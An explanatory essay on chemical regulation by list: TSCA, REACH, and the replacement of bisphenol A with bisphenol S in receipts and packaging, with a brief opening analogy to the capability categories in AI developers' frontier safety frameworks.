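# Regulation by list: regrettable substitution in chemicals and capability categories in AI safeguards

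## How chemicals are regulated by list

Bisphenol A (BPA), which is used to make hard, clear plastic, can interfere with hormones. To meet demand for "BPA-free" products, some manufacturers switched to bisphenol S, a closely related chemical that the restrictions on BPA did not name. Bisphenol S later raised many of the same concerns.

Developers of the most capable AI systems now work from lists too. A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and which safeguards it applies once a model reaches a given level. The lists are short, typically covering help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and lawmakers have begun to write similar categories into statute. If safeguards are strong in the listed domains and weaker elsewhere, misuse and the models' own failures might shift to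 the unlisted domains, much as bottle makers moved to bisphenol S. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and AI developers have worked from lists for only a few years, compared with about fifty for chemical regulators.

### Hazard, gaps and displacement

Hazard is the capacity of a substance to cause harm. Exposure is how much, how often and by what route people or wildlife come into contact with it. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, given both hazard and exposure. Asbestos sealed inside a wall has the same hazard as asbestos dust in a workshop but poses far less risk, because nobody breathes it. A substitute with a lower hazard can still raise the risk if people use more of it or if it escapes more easily from the product.

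A near-equivalent is an unlisted item that does the same job as a listed one and may do the same harm. A regrettable substitution occurs when a company replaces a harmful substance with one that proves about as harmful, or harmful in some other way. Often the harm becomes known only after the switch. At the time, the company may have much less data on the replacement than on the original, and may sincerely believe the change is an improvement.

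Two further terms are easily confused. A coverage gap is a harm that a list leaves unguarded, whether or not the list made it more common. Displacement is a rise in an unlisted harm caused by a regulator restricting a listed one. Suppose a regulator lists solvent A but not solvent B, which is just as toxic and sells 100 tonnes a year. The gap around B existed before anyone listed A. If B sells 400 tonnes a year three years later, displacement may account for all, some or none of the increase, since B may have become cheaper or a new industry may have started to use it. To find out, an investigator needs to estimate how much B would have sold without the listing, for instance by using sales in a country that did not restrict A. Companies also change ingredients without any legal restriction, because of price or something alarming that shoppers have read, so not every regrettable substitution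 is displacement.

### Two kinds of list

Chemical law uses lists in two opposite ways. An inventory names the substances already on the market, which companies may use without the review that new substances need. A company must notify the regulator before it sells a substance that is not on the inventory. A list of concern names substances that a regulator has found troubling, and anyone who uses them takes on extra duties or, at the extreme, faces a ban. Companies can go on selling substances that are not on this list as before.

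The easiest replacement for a restricted chemical is one that is on the inventory but not on the list of concern. Many old, little-studied substances fit this description because they have been on sale long enough to enter the inventory, and nobody has gathered the evidence that would put them on the list of concern.

### The American inventory

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authority over most industrial chemicals. Other laws cover pesticides, medicines, food additives and cosmetics. EPA first required manufacturers and importers to report the chemicals they already had in commerce, and in 1979 published the results as the first TSCA Inventory. Tens of thousands of substances entered the Inventory this way, and none needed a safety review first. EPA now defines the Inventory as covering every existing substance that companies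 make, process or import in the United States, except those that are exempt or excluded.

A company that wants to make a chemical not on the Inventory must send EPA a premanufacture notice, or apply for an exemption, at least 90 days before it starts, according to *TSCA Inventory*, a guide from the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. Under the 1976 text, the company had to submit the safety data it had but had no general duty to produce more. It could begin production if EPA took no action within the review period. Once the company has passed the review and started production, EPA adds the substance to the Inventory. The substance then counts as an existing chemical, and other firms can usually make it without filing a notice.

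The statute defines a chemical substance by its "particular molecular identity", so a small change to a molecule makes a different substance, which is listed separately or not at all. The Act also made it easier to switch to an old chemical than to a new one, regardless of which was safer. If EPA restricted the solvent in a company's degreaser, the company could develop a safer one, but it would have to file a notice, wait for the review, answer EPA's questions and perhaps accept an order limiting how it could use the product. It could instead immediately buy a related solvent that had been on the Inventory since 1979, with no new EPA review, even if that solvent had less toxicity data than the restricted one.

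EPA has one tool that can interrupt this move, the significant new use rule, which requires companies to notify the agency before they put a named substance to a use that the rule designates as new. EPA flags such rules in its Inventory data. But the agency has to write the rule for that substance before the switch happens, so it must predict which substance manufacturers will turn to next.

EPA can exempt a manufacturer from the standard 90-day review of a new chemical if it determines that the chemical will not present an unreasonable risk, for instance because the company will make very little of it. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* reports 137 active exemption cases on 1 April 2025, 119 with the agency and 18 with the companies that had submitted them. A company seeking an exemption must still apply to EPA and await its judgement, which a company switching to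 a chemical already on the Inventory usually does not have to do.

Restricting a chemical already on the Inventory was much harder than admitting a new one. As written in 1976, the law required EPA to show that a substance presented an unreasonable risk and then choose the least burdensome measure that would protect against it. In 1989, after about ten years of work, EPA used this power to issue a rule phasing out almost all asbestos products. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court threw out most of the rule.

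The judges did not dispute that asbestos causes cancer, but they objected that EPA had banned it without showing that each of the milder measures in the statute, such as warning labels or limits on particular uses, would fall short. They also faulted the agency's treatment of substitutes. Industry had submitted evidence that some replacements were carcinogenic and that brakes without asbestos might perform less well. The court did not expect EPA to test every possible substitute, but it held that the agency had to weigh credible evidence of this kind once it was on the record. Concern about regrettable substitution thus became one of the reasons a proven carcinogen stayed on the market. The argument that replacements may be harmful can support either a wider restriction that also covers the replacements or no restriction at all.

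EPA concluded that if it could not defend a ban on asbestos, whose deadly effects doctors had documented for decades, it had little chance of defending bans on less notorious substances. It completed no new ban of an existing chemical under this provision until after Congress rewrote the law.

Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016 with the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. The amendments removed the requirement that EPA choose the least burdensome adequate restriction. EPA now decides whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk without regard to cost, and considers cost only when it chooses the restriction. It has about three years for each risk evaluation, with a possible six-month extension, and had to have at least twenty evaluations of high-priority chemicals under way by the end of 2019. When EPA considers a ban, it must ask whether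 feasible alternatives that are better for health or the environment will be available, a question that contributed to the defeat of its earlier asbestos rule. EPA must also reach a finding on each new chemical before manufacture can start, whereas previously a company could proceed if the agency took no action. In March 2024, EPA used the amended law to ban the continuing uses of chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that American companies still imported.

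The amendments also require EPA to label every Inventory substance as active or inactive in American commerce (J. J. Keller, *Historical notes*, 2026). In the July 2025 update, the latest listed in EPA's *How to Access the TSCA Inventory*, the Inventory held 86,862 chemicals, of which 42,578 were active. About half of the permitted substances are therefore out of use. A company that wants to bring one back into use must notify EPA, which then relabels it as active, but the notice does not by itself trigger a safety review.

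If EPA ran twenty evaluations at a time and finished each in three years, it would complete between six and seven a year and need more than six thousand years to evaluate the active chemicals alone. Most of them will never need a full evaluation, but the figure shows that any single chemical on the Inventory has a very small chance of a full review in a given year. The 2016 amendments made the review of new chemicals stricter and gave EPA a workable power over old ones, but a manufacturer can still switch to an active chemical without a new review if no restriction or significant new use rule applies. Stricter review of new chemicals may even make old ones more attractive, because it makes new ones more expensive to introduce.

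### The European sequence

Europe once had the same type of inventory. It listed just over 100,000 substances that were on the market by September 1981, and only substances introduced later had to undergo systematic testing. The European Union ended this exemption for older substances with REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), a regulation that took effect in 2007 and set up the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) to run it.

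A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance in a year must first register it by filing a dossier with ECHA, and may not sell it otherwise. The rule covers both old and new substances, although companies had until 2018 to comply in full for the old ones. The data requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. This differs greatly from the American Inventory, because a European manufacturer cannot switch to a familiar substance about which nobody has filed anything. Registration still does not establish that a substance is safe, since ECHA checks that every dossier is complete but examines only a share of them in depth. Polymers are exempt, and substances sold in small amounts require little data. A near-equivalent that has had little use will tend to be in that last group when manufacturers first take an interest in it.

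Next comes the identification of substances of very high concern. As MSDS-Europe's *Candidate List of SVHC substances* summarises the criteria, a substance qualifies in one of the following ways:

- it causes cancer, damages genes or harms reproduction, with evidence strong enough for the top two categories of classification (1A or 1B);
- it persists in the environment, builds up in living things and is toxic, or it persists and builds up to a very high degree even without proof of toxicity;
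- it gives rise to an equivalent level of concern for some other reason, which the authorities must establish case by case.

A national authority, or ECHA at the request of the European Commission, prepares the case for adding a named substance to the Candidate List, the EU's list of substances of very high concern, and opens it to public comment. If nobody raises a serious objection, ECHA adds the substance. If somebody does, a committee of experts from the member states must agree unanimously to add it, and if they cannot agree, the Commission decides.

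ECHA used both routes for its two additions in February 2026. According to EU Transition Pathways' *ECHA's Member State Committee December meeting highlights*, the committee agreed that n-hexane, a common solvent, qualified under the equivalent-concern criterion because of its effects on the nervous system, the first substance to do so on that basis. The other addition, 4,4′-[2,2,2-trifluoro-1-(trifluoromethyl)ethylidene]diphenol, needed no committee decision. The Swedish Chemicals Agency's *PRIO has been updated with information about new substances* (2026) gives its shorter name, bisphenol AF. It is another relative of bisphenol A, but ECHA listed it and its salts as toxic for reproduction under a separate entry, based on evidence about bisphenol AF itself.

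These two additions brought the Candidate List to 253 entries on 4 February 2026, according to an ECHA release that appears in Debrecen Sun's *ECHA adds two hazardous chemicals to the Candidate List* (2026). Some entries cover groups, so the number of substances is higher. Listing does not ban a substance, but suppliers of articles containing more than 0.1 per cent of it by weight must tell their customers how to use them safely, and consumers have the right to ask. Manufacturers and importers of articles must notify ECHA within six months of the listing, and suppliers of the substance itself must update their safety data sheets. A product that contains a listed substance cannot carry the EU Ecolabel.

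Other bodies also build on the list, which extends its effects beyond these duties. The Swedish Chemicals Agency runs PRIO, a tool that helps companies choose which chemicals to replace. N-hexane meets none of PRIO's own criteria for a substance to phase out, but the agency treats it as one because it is on the Candidate List under the equivalent-concern provision. One entry therefore brings a substance under many rules at once. A related chemical with similar properties that is not listed avoids all the rules that depend on the entry, and the difference in treatment grows with every body that copies the list.

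Authorisation is the stronger step. ECHA recommends priority substances from the Candidate List, and the Commission may move them to the Authorisation List with a sunset date for each. After that date, nobody may use the substance unless the Commission has authorised the use or is still considering an application submitted on time. Applications are due at least 18 months before the sunset date. Applicants must analyse the alternatives, and for many substances the Commission can grant authorisation only if the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Authorisation covers use within the EU but not the import of finished articles that contain the substance.

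Restriction can stop such imports, and it does not depend on the Candidate List. A substance on the restriction list, Annex XVII of REACH, may be made, sold or used only under the conditions in its entry. These range from concentration limits to outright bans, according to Safic-Alcan, a chemicals distributor. A member state or ECHA proposes the restriction. ECHA's Risk Assessment Committee then gives an opinion on the danger, and its Socio-Economic Analysis Committee gives one on the costs and benefits, with public consultations along the way. The Commission drafts the legal text, and a committee of member-state representatives votes on it.

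The regulation gives the two ECHA committees about a year and the Commission three months for its draft, but the process takes longer in practice. ECHA proposed restricting formaldehyde in early 2019; the Commission adopted the restriction in July 2023, and its main limits began to apply in August 2026. The proposal on PFAS, a very large family of persistent fluorinated chemicals, dates from January 2023. National Law Review's *Latest Updates on Per- and Polyfluorinated Substances (PFAS)* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the expected date for the final socio-economic opinion, with the Commission's draft and the vote still to follow. Adoption would then come four years or more after the proposal. The PFAS proposal is exceptionally broad, so it is weak evidence about the usual case, but formaldehyde also took over four years.

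Estimates are longer when they count from an earlier point. In El Español's *Europa aparca su gran reforma de los químicos* (2026), the campaigner Carlos de Prada, who directs Hogar sin Tóxicos, says that more than ten years can pass between the first identification of a dangerous substance and an eventual restriction. De Prada wants faster rules and offers the figure as a possibility rather than an average. It is compatible with the roughly four years that formaldehyde took, since years of study and argument usually precede a formal proposal. On either estimate, a manufacturer's substitute that attracts suspicion today is likely to remain legal for several years.

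The EU adopts correspondingly few restrictions. The Brussels Times' *EU to tighten restrictions on hundreds of hazardous chemicals under updated plan* reports eleven adopted since 2022 and six more in the final stages. The eleven together cover hundreds of substances, so the EU does not always regulate one molecule at a time, but the authorities still have to assemble a case for each restriction.

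### The revision that did not come

The Commission promised to reopen REACH in its 2020 chemicals strategy. According to HuffPost's *La Comisión Europea entierra la reforma de los químicos peligrosos*, the planned reform would have made it possible to regulate whole groups of substances and would have dealt better with bisphenols, hormone disruptors and combined exposure to several chemicals.

After several postponements, the European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a first version of the full REACH revision in September 2025, and on 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that no proposal would follow. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that she did not think it right to reopen the regulation at a time when companies needed legal certainty and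 predictability.

REACH therefore remains in force with its structure intact, and the Commission intends to amend only the technical annexes, through a committee procedure that needs no new legislation from Parliament. Such changes can be significant. For example, the Commission could still demand more data on substances sold in small volumes, which would add to the files that hold the least data on new substitutes. Registration of polymers and an overhaul of authorisation do not appear to be under consideration. Another possible change is a mixture assessment factor, a safety margin that would allow for people's exposure to several chemicals together. The Commission's environment department drew attention in August 2026 to research supporting this factor, but National Law Review's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* notes that it was not yet clear which changes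 the Commission would pursue.

Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, had lobbied hard against reopening REACH, but some supporters of strict rules also feared a full revision. Digi24's *Comisia Europeană vrea să modifice legislația europeană privind siguranța chimicalelor eludând Parlamentul*, relaying a Politico report, quotes Julian Schenten of the environmental law group ClientEarth as saying that a full revision carried a significant risk of dismantling REACH because the file had become so political. People who wanted broader categories had to consider that a new vote might remove the existing lists.

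Two related EU proposals have advanced in the meantime, but neither carries out the group-based reform of REACH that the Commission promised in 2020. In June 2026 Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move ECHA's mandate from REACH to a separate regulation, with a single budget and rules on conflicts of interest, according to National Law Review's *Council of the EU and EP Reach Provisional Agreement for Stronger ECHA* (2026). That month they also reached a political agreement on an "omnibus" package that amends the rules on classification and labelling, cosmetics and fertilisers. Parliament voted on the package in its second October session, according to *Plenary round-up* (2026), a digest by EPRS, Parliament's research service.

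### Why regulators use lists

Despite these weaknesses, regulators have reasons to list chemicals by name, the most obvious being legal certainty. A purchasing manager can look up a substance's registry number and learn in a minute whether the company may use it, from what date and at what concentration. Under a general rule against selling anything unreasonably dangerous, the same manager would have to predict how an official, and later a judge, would assess the toxicology. Small firms without toxicologists would find that hardest. Roswall appealed to legal certainty in defending a closed REACH, and companies that have invested in complying with a list benefit when it stays the same.

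Enforcement also depends on names. An inspector who suspects that an imported toy contains a listed substance can send it to a laboratory, which can measure whether the content exceeds 0.1 per cent. Both sides can check the result. A rule covering "anything that acts like bisphenol A" would require the inspector to prove how a substance acts before proving that the toy contains it. Officials can enforce a broader category if it is defined by something a chemist can measure, such as a particular structure, but somebody has to write that definition and defend it.

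The precision that gives honest firms certainty also helps others evade the law. A manufacturer who knows exactly which molecules the law names also knows which it does not, and can design a product that falls just outside the list.

The last reason regulators act on one substance at a time is the threat of litigation, and it may be the hardest to remove. A ban takes away somebody's business, so the regulator can expect to have to defend it in court. The asbestos case shows how much an American court could demand even for a notorious substance. European judges also examine the science behind individual decisions. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the classification of certain titanium dioxide powders as suspected carcinogens by inhalation, in part because it found that ECHA's experts had made a manifest error in their use of a central study. The Court of Justice upheld the result in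 2025. A regulator that has limited staff and expects a court challenge has good reason to pick one well-documented substance and build a file that will survive.

This is a rational way to win cases, and it favours near-equivalents. The evidence is usually strongest against substances that many people have used for a long time and many laboratories have studied. Their chemical relatives have similar structures, but that is often weaker evidence of harm than a long-term animal study or a record of sick workers. It sometimes misleads, since a small change in a molecule can remove a toxic effect. Evidence against a relative usually accumulates only after manufacturers have adopted it widely enough to make people's exposure worth studying.

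## How BPA was replaced by BPS

Bisphenol S (BPS) is an unusually well-documented substitute because European regulators expected manufacturers to adopt it and measured how much they used. Manufacturers switched from BPA to BPS at different times in different products, and only part of the switch followed from a legal restriction.

### Why BPS can do the same job

A bisphenol has two phenol groups joined by a bridge. Each phenol group is a ring of six carbon atoms with a hydroxyl group (an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen atom) attached. In BPA the bridge is a carbon atom carrying two methyl groups, and in BPS it is a sulphur atom carrying two oxygen atoms. Bisphenol F (BPF) has a carbon atom carrying two hydrogen atoms, and bisphenol AF (BPAF) has BPA's bridge with fluorine in place of hydrogen. Manufacturers make all four by reacting phenol with another chemical, which is acetone for BPA,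 sulphur trioxide for BPS, formaldehyde for BPF and hexafluoroacetone for BPAF (Thoene, Dzika and colleagues, 2020, *Bisphenol S in Food Causes Hormonal and Obesogenic Effects*).

BPA's industrial uses depend on its hydroxyl groups. Manufacturers link BPA molecules through these groups into long chains to make polycarbonate, the hard, clear plastic of older baby bottles. They use the same groups to make epoxy resin for can linings, which hardens into a film between the food and the metal. In thermal paper, used for most till receipts, BPA is the developer, a weak acid held in the coating with a colourless dye. The printer's heat melts the two together, and BPA's hydroxyl groups pass hydrogen to the dye, which turns dark. BPA on a receipt is loose in the coating and can rub off on the fingers, while BPA in plastic is part of the chain and escapes mainly when heat, wear or harsh cleaning breaks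 the chain down.

Like BPA, BPS has a hydroxyl group at each end of the molecule. This makes it a drop-in substitute, meaning that it can replace BPA with little change to the existing product or process.

The phenol groups are also the reason for concern about health. Oestradiol, the body's main oestrogen, contains a phenol ring that helps to hold it in the oestrogen receptor, a protein that switches genes on or off when a hormone binds to it. BPA can occupy the same receptor and may imitate or block oestrogen, as the environmental health researcher Laura Vandenberg explains in Chemistry World. In the same article, Adrian Covaci, a toxicologist at the University of Antwerp, says that the two phenol groups account for most of BPA's oestrogenic activity, and that BPS and BPF keep both. The phenol groups that make BPA useful are therefore also largely what makes it hazardous, and a manufacturer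 looking for a substitute that will run on existing machinery will tend to choose a molecule that retains them.

Companies nonetheless had reasonable grounds for adopting BPS. It withstands heat and light better than BPA, so they could expect less of it to leak into food. Few studies had examined its health effects.

### Baby bottles and "BPA-free" labels

Canada was the first to act, announcing in 2008 that it would ban polycarbonate baby bottles containing BPA. The ban became law in 2010. *A health conundrum of bisphenol A and its alternatives* (Yang and Yu, 2025) dates the EU's first ban, also on baby bottles, to a directive of 28 January 2011. In the United States, manufacturers had already stopped using BPA in baby bottles and children's cups when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its approval for those uses in 2012, and the industry's trade association had asked for the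 change. The FDA also withdrew its approval for BPA in the coatings of infant-formula packaging in 2013. In both cases it acted because companies had abandoned the use, without finding that the use was unsafe.

These measures left BPA legal in adults' bottles, most food cans and receipts, but companies started to remove it from those products too. *Bisphenol S and F* (Rochester and Bolden, 2015) attributes this change to consumer concern. The Food Packaging Forum, a foundation that tracks research on packaging chemicals, cites both consumer pressure and tighter regulation, and notes that companies advertised the result as "BPA-free". Shoppers can't tell from that label what the manufacturer used instead. The label works like a private list with a single entry, so a company gets the same marketing benefit from switching to BPS as from switching to glass.

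*Occurrence of bisphenol S in the environment and implications for human exposure* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that by 2017 American companies were replacing BPA with BPS in consumer products faster than companies elsewhere. Federal law restricted BPA only in products for infants, so most of that shift cannot have been a direct response to the law and was therefore not displacement. But the law can also influence consumer demand, because banning a chemical from baby bottles gives every other buyer a reason to avoid it.

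It is hard to tell how much BPS manufacturers put into bottles and cans. Can makers usually treat their lining recipes as trade secrets. Some companies also switched to a different material instead of replacing BPA with another chemical, for instance by moulding the product from a plastic that needs no bisphenol.

### Receipts and the 2020 deadline

The effect of a legal restriction is much easier to see in thermal paper. In May 2014 France proposed that the EU restrict BPA in receipts, chiefly to protect the unborn children of cashiers and customers who handle them. ECHA's risk committee confirmed the risk to workers but concluded that consumers were already adequately protected. The agency's socio-economic committee estimated that the costs would outweigh the likely health benefits, but noted that everyone would share the small cost, while cashiers bore most of the harm. The European Commission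 went ahead, and *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/2235* (2016) bars thermal paper containing 0.02 per cent or more BPA by weight from the market after 2 January 2020.

The Commission knew that France had identified BPS as the most likely substitute for BPA, and that the risk committee had warned that BPS might have a similar toxicological profile and cause similar harm. But nobody had yet assessed the risk from BPS in thermal paper, so the Commission restricted BPA alone and asked ECHA to watch the market. ECHA published its last figures in *The use of bisphenol A and its alternatives in thermal paper* (2020). The table shows how many thousand tonnes of thermal paper were sold in the EU, by the developer in the coating.

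| Developer | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPA | 247 | 237 | 237 | 136 |
| BPS | 64 | 75 | 104 | 187 |
| Others | 115 | 141 | 150 | 154 |

Most manufacturers waited to replace BPA, and sales of BPA paper changed little until 2019, the last year before the deadline, when they fell by 101,000 tonnes. In the same year, sales of BPS paper rose by 83,000 tonnes and sales of paper with other developers rose by less than 4,000. Sales of BPS paper had been growing by about 15,000 tonnes a year since 2016. At that pace they would have reached about 119,000 tonnes in 2019, nearly 70,000 less than they actually did. That difference is a rough estimate of how many tonnes of BPA paper were replaced with BPS paper that year. It is probably too low, because manufacturers knew of the restriction from the end of 2016, and part of the earlier growth may have come from some of them switching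 early.

The one serious weakness in the figures is the lack of annual data on developers for most imported paper, about a quarter of the market. ECHA assumed a fixed split for each country of origin, so the figures for those imports cannot show a switch in either direction. For example, it assumed that 90 per cent of American, Japanese and South Korean paper contained BPS in every year. The members of the European Thermal Paper Association, who sold about 65 per cent of the paper, reported their own figures, which show a sharper switch. Their sales of BPA paper fell by 106,000 tonnes in 2019, and their sales of BPS paper rose by 79,000 tonnes, to two and a half times the 2018 level.

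BPS also replaced BPA in roughly equal amounts. ECHA's tonnage figures for the developer chemicals imply that a sheet of thermal paper contained about 1.3 per cent by weight of whichever bisphenol was used. That is about 65 times the legal limit for BPA, so a manufacturer could not comply by using slightly less of it.

Other developers were available, and three European firms outside the association mostly used them. The association nevertheless expected 75 per cent of the remaining BPA paper to switch to BPS, because BPS was cheap and easy to obtain. ECHA used that assumption to project 307,000 tonnes of BPS paper for 2022, almost five times the 2014 figure, but did not continue the series to check the forecast.

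The other developers were not clearly safer either. In 2020 the authorities suspected that D-8, another bisphenol, and Pergafast 201, which contains no phenol, disrupted hormones. They had already classified both as toxic to aquatic life. A third developer, the bisphenol product D-90, had no harmonised EU classification. A rule against every bisphenol would have covered D-8 and D-90 but not Pergafast 201.

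Switzerland's ban on BPA and BPS in thermal paper took effect on 1 June 2019, as Plasteurope reported in *Switzerland bans bisphenol A and bisphenol S in thermal paper*. The EU's limit, which covered only BPA, took effect seven months later.

### What people have in their urine

The body clears most bisphenols quickly, so a urine sample reflects recent exposure. Whether a laboratory detects a substance depends partly on how sensitive its method is. Comparisons over time within one programme are therefore more reliable than comparisons between surveys.

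Rochester and Bolden cite an early survey of 100 American adults with no occupational exposure, in which researchers found BPA in 95 per cent of urine samples, BPS in 78 per cent and BPF in 55 per cent. The highest BPS reading was 12.3 nanograms per millilitre, about a third of the highest BPA reading, while one person had 212 nanograms of BPF per millilitre. *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?* cites a later American survey that detected BPA in 96 per cent of samples, BPS in 89 per cent and BPF in 67 per cent. By the mid-2010s, nearly all Americans were still excreting BPA, and most were also excreting BPS.

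Yang and Yu report that in one series of American samples, the geometric mean for BPA fell by more than 80 per cent, from 2.07 micrograms per litre in 2010 to 0.36 in 2014, while the share of samples with detectable BPS rose above 70 per cent. No federal rule in those years took BPA out of products for adults, so the timing fits a switch by companies responding to their customers. However, the samples came from whichever adults the researchers could recruit, so the fall in the whole population may have been smaller.

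In Australia, BPA fell and BPS rose between 2012 and 2017, in both urine and wastewater. The wastewater data help confirm the urine results because they cover whole communities, not only people who volunteer. In Belgium, however, adults' BPA levels did not change significantly between 2015 and 2018, while their levels of five BPA alternatives rose, according to a study that the Food Packaging Forum summarises. The alternatives seem to have added to people's exposure there without replacing any BPA. In China, researchers surveying 26 provincial capitals found BPS in more than 70 per cent of 1,157 samples.

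REACH registrations also suggest a shift to BPS, though less clearly. Companies reported making or importing between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes of BPS a year in 2014 and between 10,000 and 100,000 by 2023. BPF had no registration in 2014 and was registered at 10 to 100 tonnes in 2023, but makers of existing substances in such small volumes had until 2018 to register, so BPF may already have been in use in 2014. BPS has only partly replaced BPA. The world consumed about 7.7 million tonnes of BPA in 2015, far more than the 100,000 tonnes at the top of the European range for BPS. BPS has replaced BPA in receipts and a share of consumer goods, but most polycarbonate and epoxy resin is still made from BPA.

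### How BPS compares with BPA

Rochester and Bolden reviewed the evidence on BPS and BPF in 2015. They found 1,370 papers and could use 32, of which only seven involved live animals. Seventeen of the 32 tested a substitute alongside BPA in the same laboratory assay. With BPA's oestrogenic potency set at 1, BPF averaged 1.07, with results from 0.10 to 4.83, and BPS averaged 0.32, with results from 0.01 to 0.90. In an average assay, it would take about three times as much BPS as BPA to produce the same response.

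Rochester and Bolden conclude that BPS and BPF are as hormonally active as BPA. Their averages support this for BPF, but for BPS they support only the looser claim that its potency is of the same order of magnitude as BPA's. The averages all come from cell studies, which Rochester and Bolden did not grade for quality as they did the animal studies. All three chemicals are much weaker than the natural hormone oestradiol. In one assay, BPA had roughly a hundred-thousandth of oestradiol's potency, and BPS was a little over half as potent as BPA. The trade association PlasticsEurope cites this weakness in BPA's defence, arguing that oestrogen-like effects appear only at doses high enough to be toxic in other ways.

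Those assays mostly measure activity at the receptors that act on genes in the cell nucleus, so a low score does not rule out stronger effects by other routes. In two studies of oestrogen receptors in the cell's outer membrane, BPS was at least as potent as oestradiol. In live zebrafish, 21 days in water containing BPS reduced gonad weight and egg numbers and increased malformations among the embryos. Some effects appeared at 0.5 micrograms per litre, the lowest concentration tested. Researchers at the University of Toulouse have since found that BPS stays in the body longer than BPA and reaches much higher concentrations, according to Chemistry World. If that is also true in people at ordinary doses, it could cancel out the advantage of BPS's lower potency.

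Thoene and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of BPS published between 2015 and 2019, and the results differ on whether BPS or BPA is more harmful. Two studies of developing zebrafish ranked the chemicals, from most to least toxic, as BPAF, BPA, BPF and BPS. Another zebrafish study, of how nerve cells form in the hypothalamus, found a 240 per cent change with BPS and 180 per cent with BPA. BPA did more damage than BPS to human placental cells. In human fetal testis tissue, BPS had its effect at a tenth of the dose that BPA or BPF required, and in cow eggs it more often disrupted the structure that separates the chromosomes. BPS promoted certain breast cancers at the same rate as BPA.

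Thoene and colleagues conclude that regulators should treat BPS exactly as they treat BPA. The conclusion may well be right, but the review could not have shown that BPS was harmless, because it included only studies that investigated a specific disease or injury. The 38 studies do establish that a single potency score cannot rank these chemicals, since the order changes with the tissue, the species and the effect under study.

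Evidence from people is more limited. In one hospital study, women with more BPA in their urine before conception had babies with lower birth weights and smaller heads, but the researchers saw no consistent pattern for BPS. Gestational diabetes, by contrast, has been associated with BPS but not with BPA. Other researchers have linked urinary BPS to heart disease and to obesity in children. These correlations are weak evidence of cause, because bisphenols reach people largely through packaged food, which may affect weight and blood sugar for reasons unrelated to bisphenols.

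Later reviews are more cautious about treating bisphenols as one substance. Aygün, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *Replacement bisphenols, phthalates, and micro-/nanoplastic exposures in human reproductive endocrinology*, find no support for assuming that all the substitutes are safer than BPA, or that all are more hazardous. In tissue from adult human testes, for example, BPA and several related bisphenols changed hormone output by different amounts and even in different directions. They also note that the experiments showing BPA directly blocking hormone-making enzymes used concentrations that may not reflect ordinary exposure. There is still much less human evidence on the reproductive effects of the substitutes than on those of BPA.

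Of BPA's relatives, BPAF has the clearest case against it. Its makers sell it mainly for specialised uses such as fluorinated rubbers and optical fibres, and researchers have reported that its oestrogenic and anti-androgenic effects are stronger than BPA's, according to *Application of Molecularly Imprinted Polymers in the Analysis of Waters and Wastewaters*. A manufacturer who chose a bisphenol because it was unrestricted, without considering its effects, could have replaced BPA with something worse.

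How BPS compares with BPA also depends on which estimate of BPA's toxicity is used. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) cut its safe daily intake of BPA by a factor of 20,000, from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms, because of effects on the immune system. Germany's risk-assessment institute and the European Medicines Agency disputed the new figure. A group that included Yu has used data on falling semen quality to calculate a safe dose of 0.37 nanograms for BPS. That is close to EFSA's new limit for BPA and more than 10,000 times lower than the old one. However, the BPS figure and the new BPA limit are based on different harms and methods, so they do not show that the chemicals are equally toxic.

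### Twelve years to a listing

The EU built its case against BPS separately and largely from scratch. ECHA put BPS on its evaluation plan in 2014 as a suspected hormone disruptor, and Belgium, which carried out the evaluation, required companies to supply further tests. In 2019 Belgium proposed that the EU classify BPS as toxic for reproduction in category 1B, BPA's category since 2016. The EU agreed, and in January 2023 ECHA added BPS to the Candidate List. It had added BPA in 2017 and bisphenol B, a less common relative, in 2021, and it added BPAF in February 2026.

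ECHA listed BPS twelve years after the EU first restricted BPA, in the baby-bottle directive of January 2011, and thirteen years after Canada's law of 2010. The delay that matters most for receipts is six years, and it is harder to excuse because the Commission had already named BPS as the substitute to watch in the text of the BPA restriction. By the time ECHA listed BPS, the restriction's 2020 deadline had been in force for three years, and listing alone does not remove BPS from receipts.

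European regulators now place BPS in the same hazard class as BPA, which is enough to call the switch a regrettable substitution. But the class does not rank the chemicals in it, so finding out whether cashiers are better or worse off with BPS would require measuring how much of it they absorb from receipts and what it does at that dose. The Commission restricted BPA without assessing BPS in this way.

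The EU's rules on food packaging have gone further. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/3190* (2024) bans BPA from plastics, coatings, inks, adhesives and several other materials that touch food. It entered into force in January 2025, and most products had to comply by 20 July 2026. The deadline is 20 January 2028 for professional food-production equipment and for single-use packaging for preserved fruit, vegetables and fish. Coatings for containers of more than 1,000 litres and certain filtration membranes are exempt, as long as no detectable BPA migrates into the food.

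The same regulation also bans other "hazardous" bisphenols. It defines a bisphenol by structure, as two hydroxyphenyl groups joined by a single bridging atom, but it bans only those that the EU has already classified in the top categories for cancer, genetic damage, reproductive toxicity or hormone disruption. BPS meets that test through its 2019 file. A new bisphenol is not banned until it is classified this way. Regulators must therefore still build a case against each bisphenol, but once they have classified it, they do not need a separate ban for food packaging.

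The European Commission also removed BPS from the list of starting substances that manufacturers may use in food-contact plastics. A company that replaced BPA with BPS in a food container before 2025 was using a substance that EU law expressly authorised, and could reasonably have taken the listing as a sign of safety.

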